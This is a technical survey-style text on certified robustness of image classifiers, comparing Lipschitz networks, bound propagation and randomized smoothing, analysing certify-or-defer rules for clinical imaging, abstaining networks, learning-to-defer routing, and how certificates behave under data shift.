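Dhar and colleagues also attacked versions of HyCAS trained against attacks. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 86.9% when the attacks could change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. Such a change can have an ℓ2 size of about 12 in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The certificates cover, at best, about 41% of the X-rays at a size of 1. Part of this gap comes from the certificates being conservative, and part may come from attacks that were too weak. Dhar and colleagues note that attackers have often broken random defences by averaging over the noise.

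### How the methods compare

| Method | Main source of looseness | Work per image | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | One constant for all images | One run of the network | Certain |
| Bound propagation | Gaps at units that may be on or off | Bounds for every layer, more if cases are split | Certain |
| Randomized smoothing | Only the class probabilities enter the proof | Often 100,000 runs | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% |

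"Certain" here refers to the mathematical network. Computers round their results, so an implementation also has to allow for rounding errors.

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing still certifies more images than LipNeXt. Lin and colleagues measured 34.6% for ordinary smoothing after training on noise, while Hu and colleagues report 22.4% for LipNeXt. The base networks and training differ, so the method alone may not explain the gap. The two approaches are close at smaller radii on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt without extra data certified about 59% at a radius of 0.28, and Dhar and colleagues report 60.2% for ordinary smoothing at 0.25.

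A hospital that certifies thousands of images a day would need far less computation with a Lipschitz network than with smoothing, because the network runs once per image instead of 100,000 times. But the hospital would have to train that network from scratch and accept lower ordinary accuracy. Smoothing can use any architecture, even one whose weights are hidden, though in practice the network must handle noisy images. Bound propagation suits smaller networks for which the exact range of the outputs matters. Lin and colleagues say that relaxation methods such as bound propagation, as well as Lipschitz methods, often have trouble with large modern architectures, but the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt partly contradicts their claim about Lipschitz methods.

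The methods can also be combined. Qiao and colleagues first turn the image into features with an encoder whose Lipschitz constant is 1, then add noise to the features and smooth only the classifier that follows. The encoder never increases distances, so a radius of 0.3 in feature space is also a valid radius for the image. The encoder also runs only once per image, so processing the noisy copies takes much less computation.

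### Rotations, brightness and other parametrised changes

A radius of 0.64 covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.42 grey levels in a 224-by-224 picture. Increasing the radius to 15 would cover ten grey levels, but it would not help, because a change of that size could also replace part of the picture with something else. A better threat model includes only the changes that matter and describes them with a few parameters, such as an amount of added brightness b or an angle of rotation.

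A brightness change adds the same value b, between −B and B, to every pixel of the image x, so bound propagation can treat b as the network's only input. If the bounds are too loose over the full range of b, the range can be split into 100 pieces, with one run for each. Splitting is infeasible for arbitrary changes, because halving the range of every pixel value would create 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces.

Smoothing also works if the random noise shifts the brightness of the whole image instead of changing each pixel separately. Adding 5 grey levels and then 8 is the same as adding 13, so random brightness shifts behave like the Gaussian noise in the theorem, but in one dimension. If the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the top class, the certified range is 1.28 × 20, or about 26 grey levels in either direction. This assumes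 that no pixel reaches black or white, where further shifts would have no effect. Changing the contrast multiplies all pixel values by a factor, so the noise has to be added to the logarithm of that factor, because multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms.

A worst-case certificate covers only the changes its threat model allows. If the threat model allows only uniform changes in brightness, the certificate does not cover a photograph in which one half becomes 5 grey levels brighter and the other half 6.

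Rotation is harder because an image is a grid of pixels. After a turn of 3 degrees, most grid points fall between the original pixels, and the computer fills them in by averaging neighbouring pixels. A turn of 3 degrees followed by one of 5 therefore gives a slightly blurrier image than a single turn of 8, so the smoothing theorem does not apply directly.

A certificate can instead combine ordinary ℓ2 radii at a list of rotation angles. Suppose each degree of rotation provably changes a particular image by at most 20 in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 radius slightly above 0.2 then covers 0.01 degrees on either side of an angle. The certificate covers every rotation from −10 to 10 degrees if the classifier gives the same label, with at least that radius, at 1,000 angles spaced 0.02 degrees apart. If the radius is 0.3 at every angle, the certificate also covers any additional change to the rotated image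 with an ℓ2 norm below about 0.1.

Certifying the whole range of angles takes 1,000 runs of a Lipschitz network. Smoothing takes two minutes per angle, so it would need more than 30 hours for one image. The failure probabilities of the smoothing certificates also add up. If each of the 1,000 certificates may fail with probability 0.001, together they give no useful guarantee for the range. To keep the total at 0.001, each certificate may fail with a probability of at most one in a million.

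## Can a certified margin decide which cases go to a human?

A clinic can use the certified radius r(x) of an image as its confidence score. It chooses a size ε and applies this rule:

answer f(x) if r(x) ≥ ε, and defer otherwise.

The clinic computes the radius for the image it receives, but a transmission fault or a deliberate attack may have changed some pixel values since the camera took it. The rule protects against bounded perturbations, here any change smaller than ε, whatever caused it.

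### What an accepted answer guarantees

Suppose the original image x and the received image x′ satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ < ε. If the rule accepts x′, the certified radius at x′ is at least ε, so the classifier f gives every image closer than ε to x′, including x, the same label as x′. Therefore f(x′) = f(x), and the clinic gets the label the classifier would have given the original.

The number of accepted errors can still rise. Suppose the classifier mislabels 60 of 1,000 original photographs, and 45 of the 60 have a radius below ε. If no photograph is altered, the clinic defers those 45 and accepts 15 errors. An adversary could move some of the 45 deeper into the region of the wrong label, where the radius exceeds ε, and the rule would then accept them. In the worst case it accepts all 60 errors, but no more, because an accepted label is wrong only if the classifier's label for the original was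 already wrong. So accepted errors, as a share of all cases, never exceed the classifier's error rate on all the original photographs, which is 6% here.

This limit does not apply to selective risk, because the adversary can also push correctly labelled photographs towards a boundary until the clinic defers them. If the clinic accepts only 300 of the 940 correct answers along with the 60 errors, selective risk is 60/360, or about 17%.

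### Why a clean image needs twice the radius

An unaltered image with a radius just above ε passes the rule, but a small perturbation towards the decision boundary can bring its radius below ε. How large must the original radius be to prevent this?

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2·L. A change of size s to the image can shrink the logit margin by at most √2·L·s, so it can shrink the radius by at most s. If the original radius is at least 2ε, the radius stays above ε after any change smaller than ε, so the rule accepts the altered image, and its label stays the same.

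With L = 1 and ε = 0.2, an image passes the rule if its logit margin is at least 0.28, but it needs a margin of 0.57 to be sure of still passing after a change of size ε. An image with a margin of 0.5 has a radius of 0.35, so it passes, but such a change could reduce its radius to 0.15, which is below the required 0.2.

The same argument works for randomized smoothing when the class probabilities are exact, because moving the image by s reduces the certified radius by at most s. Estimating the probabilities from noisy copies adds random variation, so in practice an image needs a radius slightly above 2ε to stay accepted. With noise of 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.95, so if ε is above 0.48, no image is certain to stay accepted. Linear relaxation may not have this property, because it computes new linear bounds for each image, and these can be looser around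 the altered image.

The chest X-ray results for HyCAS suggest how many correct answers might be sent to human review, if we assume its radii are valid despite the gap in the proof. With noise of 0.25 and ε = 0.5, a hospital would get 619 correct answers on 1,000 unaltered X-rays. Only 386 of these have a radius of at least 1 and are certain to stay correct under any change smaller than ε. The other 233 might go to a radiologist.

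### What a lower threshold gives up

The clinic could instead accept images with a radius of at least ε/2. This threshold is enough to stop a change smaller than ε from turning one accepted answer into a different accepted answer. If the rule accepts both the original and the altered image, the point halfway between them lies less than ε/2 from each, so it must have the same label as both.

A deferral threshold smaller than ε, the largest change considered, does not protect the images that the clinic would have deferred. For example, suppose a classifier uses a single measurement and answers "healthy" below 0 and "diseased" above it, and ε is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a diseased patient at 0.3 is too close to the boundary, so a doctor would see the case. A change of 0.9 moves the measurement to −0.6, and the classifier then accepts the case and answers "healthy". With a threshold of 1,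 it would have deferred the changed case.

| Threshold for the received image | When does an accepted label match the classifier's label for the original? | Original radius that guarantees acceptance after a change |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Always | 2ε |
| ε/2 | If the rule would also accept the original | 1.5ε |

The higher threshold is safer for a clinic that relies on doctors for its doubtful cases, because the lower one leaves those cases open.

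### Detecting a change is about half as hard as seeing through it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a classifier that only has to notice something is wrong and abstain can handle changes to the input twice as large as one that has to answer correctly.

He counts a detector as robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every change up to ε, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. From such a detector he builds a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes up to ε/2:

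1. Run the detector on the received image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the received image lies within ε/2 of the original. The search can succeed, because the original is within the search radius and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is correct.

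The converse uses the lower threshold from the table. If a classifier withstands changes up to ε/2, a detector can reject any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. By the halfway argument, this detector withstands changes up to ε. It also rejects some unaltered images, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Neither construction is practical for an ordinary neural network, because searching the neighbourhood of an image is intractable. But both work without extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He therefore uses the theorem to check published claims. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier of the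 time reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection.

Results for certified methods closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier was correct on 39% of images when every pixel value could change by up to 4 grey levels, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8 levels. In the next pair Tramèr compares, a classifier reached 33% at 8 levels and a detector reached 32% at 16. Two pairs of results on one dataset are limited evidence, and he notes that the theorem means less for certified methods because unlimited computing could improve the certificates.

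The factor of two depends on measuring changes by distance. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies an adversary who can move an image's features arbitrarily far, but only along a few randomly chosen directions. It proves that classifiers without an abstain option are vulnerable to this adversary, while a classifier that abstains can be robust. For example, the classifier can abstain when an image's features are too far from those of the nearest training image. A long move in random directions is unlikely to end close to a training image of another class. Abstaining helps much more in this setting, but a real attacker would not choose directions at random.

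### Networks with a built-in abstain output

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the deferral rule inside the network. Their GloRo Nets have an extra output for "abstain" beside the ordinary class logits. If j is the class with the highest logit and K_i limits how fast logit i can change, the abstain logit is

z_abstain = max over i ≠ j of [z_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε].

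The formula adds to each competing logit the most it could gain within ε and the most the winning logit could lose. If the winning logit is still the largest, no change of that size can alter the label. With logits of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.5 and all the limits equal to 1, the abstain logit at ε = 0.3 is 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, which is below 2.0, so the network answers. At ε = 0.5 it is 2.1, so the network abstains.

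Training treats "abstain" as a class that is never correct. The loss therefore penalizes both wrong answers and correct answers that the network can't certify, which discourages steep changes in the logits. On CIFAR-10, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.8, compared with roughly ten million for an ordinary network.

At a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the GloRo Net labelled 77.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and could certify 58.4% as both correct and robust. The rule would therefore defer 18.6% of the images even though the network labelled them correctly. An ordinary network of the same design was correct on 85.7% but could certify none. Randomized smoothing certified 64.2%, but it took about ten hours to certify the whole test set, while the GloRo Net took less than half a second.

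A single constant for the whole network must cover its steepest point, but Leino and colleagues prove that this does not limit, in principle, which images can be certified. If a network can certify a finite set of images with constants measured separately around each one, then some network can certify the same images with a single constant. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

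Abstaining can also waste a human's time when the uncertainty makes no practical difference. Suppose the logits for retinopathy grades 2 and 3 are almost equal and all others are much lower. The classifier cannot certify either grade, but patients with either grade need a specialist. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) offers a weaker condition for such cases. Its networks answer if they can certify that no other class can enter a small group of leading classes, and abstain otherwise.

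### Using an attack to estimate the margin

If a network has no useful certificate, the clinic could run its own attack on each image it receives. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) tested this with a classifier trained on attacked images. The system searches for a change of at most γ that alters the label, and abstains if it finds one.

An attack can only give an upper bound on the input margin. Finding an adversarial example close to the image therefore justifies abstaining, but failing to find one doesn't show that the margin is large enough. The system accepts exactly those images for which the attack fails, so its accepted answers are not certified. If the attack is too weak, the system will accept fragile answers, whereas the risk with a loose certificate is needless deferral.

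The table below shows Laidlaw and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of all images for which the system accepted a wrong answer under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

| Abstention threshold γ, in grey levels | Correct answers, unaltered images | Deferred | Wrong answers | Wrong answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
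| 4 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

At a threshold of 8, equal to the size of the attack, wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 11.7%. This rise would be possible even with an exact margin, because the adversary can move wrong answers out of the deferred group, but the total would stay below 22.9%. The experiment does not show how much of the rise came from such moves and how much from failed searches.

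They also trained networks with a learned abstain output, which needs only one run per image. On one of these networks, each of the six test attacks alone caused wrong answers on between 13.5% and 30.1% of images, and at least one of the six succeeded on 35.8%. A clinic that checked its images with only one of these attacks would have missed many fragile answers.

### What the proved trade-off says about accuracy

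In the table above, every increase in the threshold lowers both the errors under attack and the number of correct answers. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) that this happens for any abstain region if the boundary between the two classes stays fixed.

Their *nominal error* is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or defers. Their *adversarial error* is the share of altered inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. Suppose the clinic enlarges the abstain region to take in another 100 of 1,000 unaltered images, 92 of which the classifier had labeled correctly. The nominal error rises by 9.2 percentage points, because the other eight already counted as errors. The adversarial error falls by the share of all altered images that lie in the added region and would have been labeled incorrectly.

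The result follows almost directly from the definitions, which penalize deferring an unaltered input but not an altered one. It does not imply that the classifier makes more mistakes. In this example, errors on accepted, unaltered images fall by eight, just as Laidlaw and Feizi's fell from 22.9% to 2.6%. In selective classification terms, the clinic gives up coverage.

Moving the boundary through training can improve both accuracy on unaltered images and error under attack, within limits. One of Laidlaw and Feizi's learned networks answered 64.4% of unaltered images correctly with an attack error of 28.2%, slightly better on both measures than their search with a threshold of 4. Earlier work had proved that for some tasks, no classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack. By Tramèr's theorem, adding an option to abstain only moves this limit to changes twice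 as large.

### Errors and floods of deferrals

An adversary may want to make the clinic accept a wrong diagnosis or to overwhelm its staff with deferred cases. The certify-or-defer rule protects much better against the first harm than the second. The rule accepts any unaltered image with a radius between ε and 2ε, but a small change to that image might cause a deferral. Raising ε guards against larger changes but also defers more unaltered images. Unlike a confident error, a sudden rise in deferrals at least alerts the staff.

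Measures of robustness often don't account for the burden of these deferrals. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) examined a method for classifying handwritten digits that rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. On 75.5% of digits, it gave no wrong answers under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel, about five grey levels, could make it reject the image. An adversary could therefore have stopped the system from answering on almost all the digits, using changes that a person would barely notice.

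Chen and colleagues therefore make the cost of a rejection depend on the size s of the change. In one version, rejecting an image costs as much as an error if s is below a chosen fraction of ε, and nothing above it. In another, the cost falls gradually:

cost of rejection = (1 − s/ε)^t.

With t = 1, the loss is 1 for rejecting an unaltered image, 0.75 for rejecting one with a change of ε/4, and 0 for rejecting one with a change of ε. The total loss for an image is the largest loss an adversary can cause through either an error or a rejection.

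They also prove what a margin-based rule can achieve with two classes. Let the rule defer every image within βε of the boundary, and count a rejection as an error if the change was at most αε. The share of images on which the rule can fail is then no larger than the share on which the underlying classifier fails, without any deferral, under changes up to

ε′ = max{(α + β)·ε, (1 − β)·ε}.

With β = 1, this is the certify-or-defer rule with an exact margin. If every rejection also counts as an error (α = 1), ε′ is 2ε, the radius an image needs to guarantee an answer. If rejecting an altered image doesn't count as an error (α = 0) and β = ½, ε′ is ε/2, which is Tramèr's factor of two. Between these extremes, the best β makes the two terms equal. For example, if rejections count as errors for changes up to ε/4, the best β is 0.375, and ε′ is 0.625ε. A clinic that cares about large numbers of deferrals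 should therefore defer a narrower band around the boundary than one that cares only about errors.

Chen and colleagues' own method abstains when predictions for inputs near the image are inconsistent. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. As with Laidlaw and Feizi's system, this result applies to particular attacks, and the method provides no certificate for individual images.

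### Choosing among several experts

A hospital may have several specialists and several models, each good at different cases. *Learning to defer* trains a routing rule that scores each of them on an image and sends the image to the one with the highest score. An adversary can also attack this rule, changing which specialist or model receives the image without changing the diagnosis any of them would give.

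Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on CIFAR-100 in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. One model worked with three simulated experts, each right 94% of the time on its own categories. One expert covered only a few categories, and the attacker knew this. An existing routing rule was 72.8% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 17.2% when attacks caused general misrouting, and to 13.4% when they sent images to the expert with few categories.

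Their alternative, SARD, trains the routing scores to stay steady when the image changes slightly. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67.0%, which is 5.8 percentage points lower than without SARD. It was 49.8% under general misrouting and 64.8% when the attack targeted the weak expert. On an object detection task, SARD lowered average precision on unaltered images by only half a point and raised it from 9.7 to 39.0 under general misrouting.

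Under SARD's theorem, if training brings the loss it minimizes close to the lowest possible value, the average routing loss under attack is also close to the best achievable. The best achievable loss may itself be high, and unlike a certificate, the theorem gives no radius within which a particular patient's image keeps its route. A hospital that needed such a radius could apply a Lipschitz certificate to the routing scores, since the highest score decides the route just as the highest logit decides a label.

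The analysis also assumes that the changes affect where a case is sent but not the answer it gets there. This is plausible for a doctor who can't see a change of a few grey levels, but less so for the model, which may also be sent the case and reads the same altered pixels. Montreuil and colleagues leave the model's defence to separate methods.

### Radius or confidence?

A stable label can still be wrong. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that a constant function always has a certificate. If a classifier called every eye healthy, no change to any photograph could alter its answer. The certify-or-defer rule would then accept all 366 of Mardhani's validation photographs at any ε, and 42% of the answers would be wrong. The rule will also defer a photograph that a classifier labels correctly if the photograph lies very close to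 the classifier's boundary.

Balcan and colleagues define a *reliability radius* that also guarantees correctness, provided the true labelling rule belongs to a known family, as in PQ learning. In the earlier interval example, with diseased patients at 3 and 6 and healthy ones at 1 and 9, every possible interval contains all values from 3 to 6. At 4.5, "diseased" has a reliability radius of 1.5, because any original measurement closer than that must also have come from a diseased patient. At 2.6 the possible intervals disagree, so the learner abstains. An ordinary classifier using the interval from 2 to 8 would label 2.6 diseased with a certified radius of 0.6, although the true interval might start at 2.9.

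The reliability radius shrinks under attack, as the certified radius does. A change of 1 can move the measurement from 4.5 to 5.5, leaving only 0.5 of the radius.

For some certificates, ranking images by radius gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. In a Lipschitz network with one constant, the radius is the logit margin divided by a fixed number, so both scores have the same risk–coverage curve. The certificate only gives the threshold a meaning, so that the clinic can choose a size of change to the image instead of tuning a number on labelled cases. Similarly, the simple smoothing formula ranks images by the share of noisy copies that vote for the top class. The order can differ slightly in GloRo Nets with different limits for different logits, and in methods that compute a separate bound around each image.

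The vote share can differ greatly from the network's own confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compared certified radii with softmax scores for two smoothed networks and found very little correlation. Some images had high confidence and a small radius, and others had low confidence and a large radius. This can happen because smoothing counts only which class wins on each noisy copy. If a network gives 0.4 to one class and 0.3 to each of two others on every copy, all the votes agree and the radius reaches its maximum. Many ImageNet images shared this maximum radius, so the radius could not rank them for deferral.

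A low correlation doesn't show which score is better at finding errors. Comparing risk–coverage curves for both scores on the same classifier would, but there seems to be no published curve that uses the certified radius as the score, though the literature is large and one may exist. The closest result is Laidlaw and Feizi's table, which uses margins estimated by attack. Selective risk on unaltered images, calculated from that table, is 22.9% at full coverage, 10.0% at a coverage of 0.70 and 5.0% at 0.52. The margin clearly helps identify errors, but the experiment has no curve for confidence on the same classifier.

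*ShiftGuard* found that a geometric score can do worse than the highest class probability at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. The geometric score was a distance between features, not a certified radius. Compared with the highest class probability, the chance that a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one was about 0.10 lower for the distance alone and 0.04 lower for the distance combined with two confidence scores.

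Until someone measures both curves, a clinic has good reason to keep confidence as the main score and add the radius as a second condition, letting the model answer only if both are high enough. The confidence threshold limits errors on ordinary images, to the extent that the calibration cases resemble new ones. The radius condition ensures that an accepted label is the one the original image would have received. An adversary might still raise the confidence of an answer that was already wrong, so the clinic would also need a certified limit on confidence.

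## What does a certificate still say when the data shift?

A certificate for an image from a new scanner is as valid as one for an image from the old scanner, because the proofs described earlier do not depend on where an image came from. But a valid certificate can be of little use on shifted data. The shift may be larger than the radius, the certified label may be wrong, or the radii may shrink until most cases go to a human. A shift can also make some newer certificates false, because they depend on calibration data.

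### Changes larger than the radius

Suppose a hospital certifies its old photographs and wants to know whether a new camera would have led to the same labels for the same eyes. The new camera adds 0.1 to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 grey levels, and its ℓ2 size is

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39.

Published radii are far smaller than the brightness change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports an ImageNet classifier that is provably right on 49% of images under changes of up to 127/255, or about 0.5. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 48% at a radius of 0.75 for a much larger network. The brightness change is about 50 times this larger radius.

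The old certificates therefore don't guarantee anything about the new camera's images, though a classifier may still be accurate on brighter pictures that no certificate covers.

A certificate can cover larger changes if someone describes them in advance, as with the brightness and rotation certificates discussed earlier. *GSmooth* (2022) does this for named transformations such as zoom blur. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) instead learns the set of changes from examples, including the common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing over the learned set raised accuracy on perturbed images to 92.5%, about two points above the best uncertified method, but it did worse than ordinary training against attacks on images from outside that set. A hospital would need examples of a new camera's effects before it could certify against them.

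### Stable labels that are wrong

It makes more sense to compute a new certificate for each image that arrives. That certificate is valid, but it applies to whatever label the classifier gives, even if it is wrong. Many certified labels are wrong even without a shift, as Zargarbashi and colleagues' results for a smoothed network on ordinary ImageNet images show. The last column is calculated from the other two.

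| Required radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Wrong among certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17.4% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 9.7% |

These rows are four points on a risk–coverage curve that uses the certified radius as the score. The radius clearly helps find errors on unshifted images, though again there is no confidence curve to compare it with.

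After a shift, a large radius may no longer indicate a correct label. Qiao and colleagues show this with Colored-MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits that the classifier must sort into 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. In the training images, one colour mostly goes with the low digits and the other with the high ones, and in the test images the pairing is reversed. A smoothed classifier labelled 21% of the test images correctly, much worse than guessing, compared with 72% of the uncoloured digits.

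A classifier that relies on colour can be very stable. If a digit covers 100 pixels, turning it from pure red to pure green changes 200 values by 1, an ℓ2 change of about 14. The classifier's wrong labels could therefore have large certified radii, and the certify-or-defer rule would accept them.

The usual summary figure, the *average certified radius*, is the mean radius over all test images, with the radius set to zero for every wrong label. It fell from 0.37 on the uncoloured digits to 0.07 on the coloured ones. If the accuracy figures are for the same smoothed classifier, most of that drop came from lost accuracy, since the average among correctly labelled digits fell only from about 0.51 to 0.33. The summary figure leaves out the actual radii of wrong labels, which matter for deferral because a clinic computes the radius without knowing whether the label is right.

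### Shrinking radii

Radii can also shrink while the predicted labels stay correct. Suppose a smoothed classifier uses noise of 0.25 and the clinic requires a radius of 0.25. If 90% of the noisy copies of an image agree on the right class, the radius is 0.32 and the classifier answers. If haze lowers the agreement to 80%, the radius falls to 0.21 and the case goes to a human, even though the majority is still right.

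Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how certified radii change under natural-looking corruptions. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the CIFAR-10 test images, and computed a new certificate for each image from 100,000 noisy copies. The table shows their results for a network trained with Gaussian noise of 0.25.

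| Test images | Average certified radius | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.461 | |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | −6% |
| Blurs and elastic distortion | 0.353 | −23% |
| Weather, brightness and contrast | 0.301 | −35% |
| – brightness only | 0.439 | −5% |
| – frost only | 0.347 | −25% |
| – fog only | 0.187 | −59% |
| – lower contrast only | 0.137 | −70% |

At the highest severity, the average for the weather group fell by up to 54%. Two other training methods, designed to enlarge the radii, did better on uncorrupted images but had similar drops. On ImageNet, the average fell from 0.600 to 0.256 across all corruptions.

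Brightness changes did little harm, even though on images this small any uniform change of more than about four grey levels exceeds the largest radius smoothing could have certified. Fog and low contrast did far more harm. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by spatial frequency. Fog is a low-frequency change that varies smoothly over large areas, while pixel noise varies from one point to the next. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies. The noise is therefore strongest relative to the photographs at high frequencies, so training on it mostly makes the network less sensitive to high-frequency changes.

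To check this, they added single-frequency patterns to the images, each with ℓ2 size 4. For all three training methods, the average radius was below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies but stayed large at high frequencies. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the particular corruptions in the benchmark.

One remedy, FourierMix, alters training images at every frequency. It randomly scales the strength and shifts the phase of each frequency, then mixes the result with geometrically altered copies. The method also penalizes the network for giving different outputs on different copies of the same image. Together, the augmentation and the penalty raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.460, and under fog from 0.187 to 0.275.

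Much of the gain came from the penalty. Ordinary noise training with a similar penalty already reached 0.439 on CIFAR-10-C. On corrupted ImageNet images it reached 0.395, and adding FourierMix raised that only to 0.399. The best figure on clean ImageNet images was 0.751, so the gap between clean and corrupted images remained.

All these averages mix lost accuracy with lost radius, which affect a clinic very differently. An average can halve because every radius halves, which sends more cases to a human. It can also halve because half of the correct labels become wrong, and the classifier may still answer some of the newly misclassified cases because their radii remain large enough. Sun and colleagues argue that the corrupted images are not too hard, because other networks trained for corruptions stayed accurate on them. That result supports their claim but doesn't measure how much accuracy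 the smoothed networks lost.

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) later reported both quantities on the same benchmark. The figures below compare the mildest corruptions with the most severe. The last column is the first divided by the second.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy | Average radius of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
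| Gaussian noise | 0.392 → 0.298 | 68.6% → 59.6% | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Stability training | 0.341 → 0.267 | 67.0% → 55.0% | 0.51 → 0.49 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.490 → 0.404 | 68.1% → 58.6% | 0.72 → 0.69 |

Accuracy and radius contributed about equally to the drop for the network trained on plain noise, but most of the drop for the other two came from accuracy. The deferral rate is still unknown, because an image can drop out of the accuracy figure either because its label became wrong or because it lost the clear majority that a certificate requires, and the rule would defer it only in the second case.

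Certified results on one test set can be a poor guide to results on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained the same networks from different random starting points and checked whether those with unusually high certified robustness on one test set also did well on a second. The correlation was strong for handwritten digits but weak for images of frost on Mars. If a hospital trains ten networks and keeps the one with the best certified accuracy, that network's advantage may be due to chance on the hospital's own test images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also notes that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness around images from a strongly shifted distribution.

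### Certificates calibrated on past data

Smoothing usually needs thousands of noisy copies of every image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, avoid this by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the image alone what share of its noisy copies would vote for each class. The surrogate can overestimate, so they measure its errors on calibration images for which they do run the noisy copies. They then choose an offset δ that covers most of the overestimates. If q is the highest predicted share, the radius is

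σ·Φ⁻¹(q − δ).

With noise of 0.25, a predicted share of 0.92 and an offset of 0.05, the radius is 0.28.

On CIFAR-10, RRISE certified 70.3% of images with the correct label, compared with 70.9% for direct sampling with 10,000 copies. After about 50,000 images, RRISE had used less computation in total than direct sampling. But the main experiments allow a failure probability of 25%, so up to a quarter of all images may receive a radius that is too large. If the system certifies only 40% of images, these failures could in principle make up more than half of the certified ones. Park and colleagues also test lower failure probabilities, down to 1%.

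In ordinary smoothing, the failure probability comes from the random noise, which the clinic draws afresh for each image, so a limit of 0.1% applies to every image from any scanner. In RRISE, it is an average over images exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose the surrogate overestimates the share by 0.10 on every image from a new scanner. An image with a predicted share of 0.92 then has a true share of 0.82 and a true radius of 0.23, but RRISE reports 0.28. It overstates the radius on all the scanner's other images too. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes exchangeability, and suggest monitoring or recalibrating the system when the inputs change.

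An adversarial attack also shifts the data. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes the altered pixels as input, so an adversary may be able to raise its predicted share without raising the true one. Park and colleagues' proof covers new images drawn like the calibration images, which excludes attacked images. The proof also guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label stays constant near the image, but the system returns the surrogate's label. RRISE gives the certify-or-defer rule no guarantee under attack, because the rule computes the radius for the image it receives, and the adversary may have chosen that image.

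Zargarbashi and colleagues do allow for attacks. Their *proxy certificate* replaces the expensive decision with a cheap test:

1. Run the expensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's confidence.
3. Find the lowest confidence threshold that approves very few of the images that failed the expensive certificate.

At deployment, the system adds noise once to the received image and approves the label if the confidence is above the threshold. An approval is false if an attack has changed the label. An attack can do this only if the original image would have failed the computationally intensive certificate, so limiting approvals of such images also limits false approvals.

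The limit has to be stricter on the calibration images because they have not been attacked. To keep false approvals below a share α of all images under changes of size r, the calibration limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With α = 5% and noise of 0.5, this gives 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.41% at 0.5. At 0.75 it gives 0.08%, which 500 calibration images cannot meet. Conformal risk control adds one error to the count, so even a perfect result counts as 1/501, or 0.2%. A variant that uses many noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this problem.

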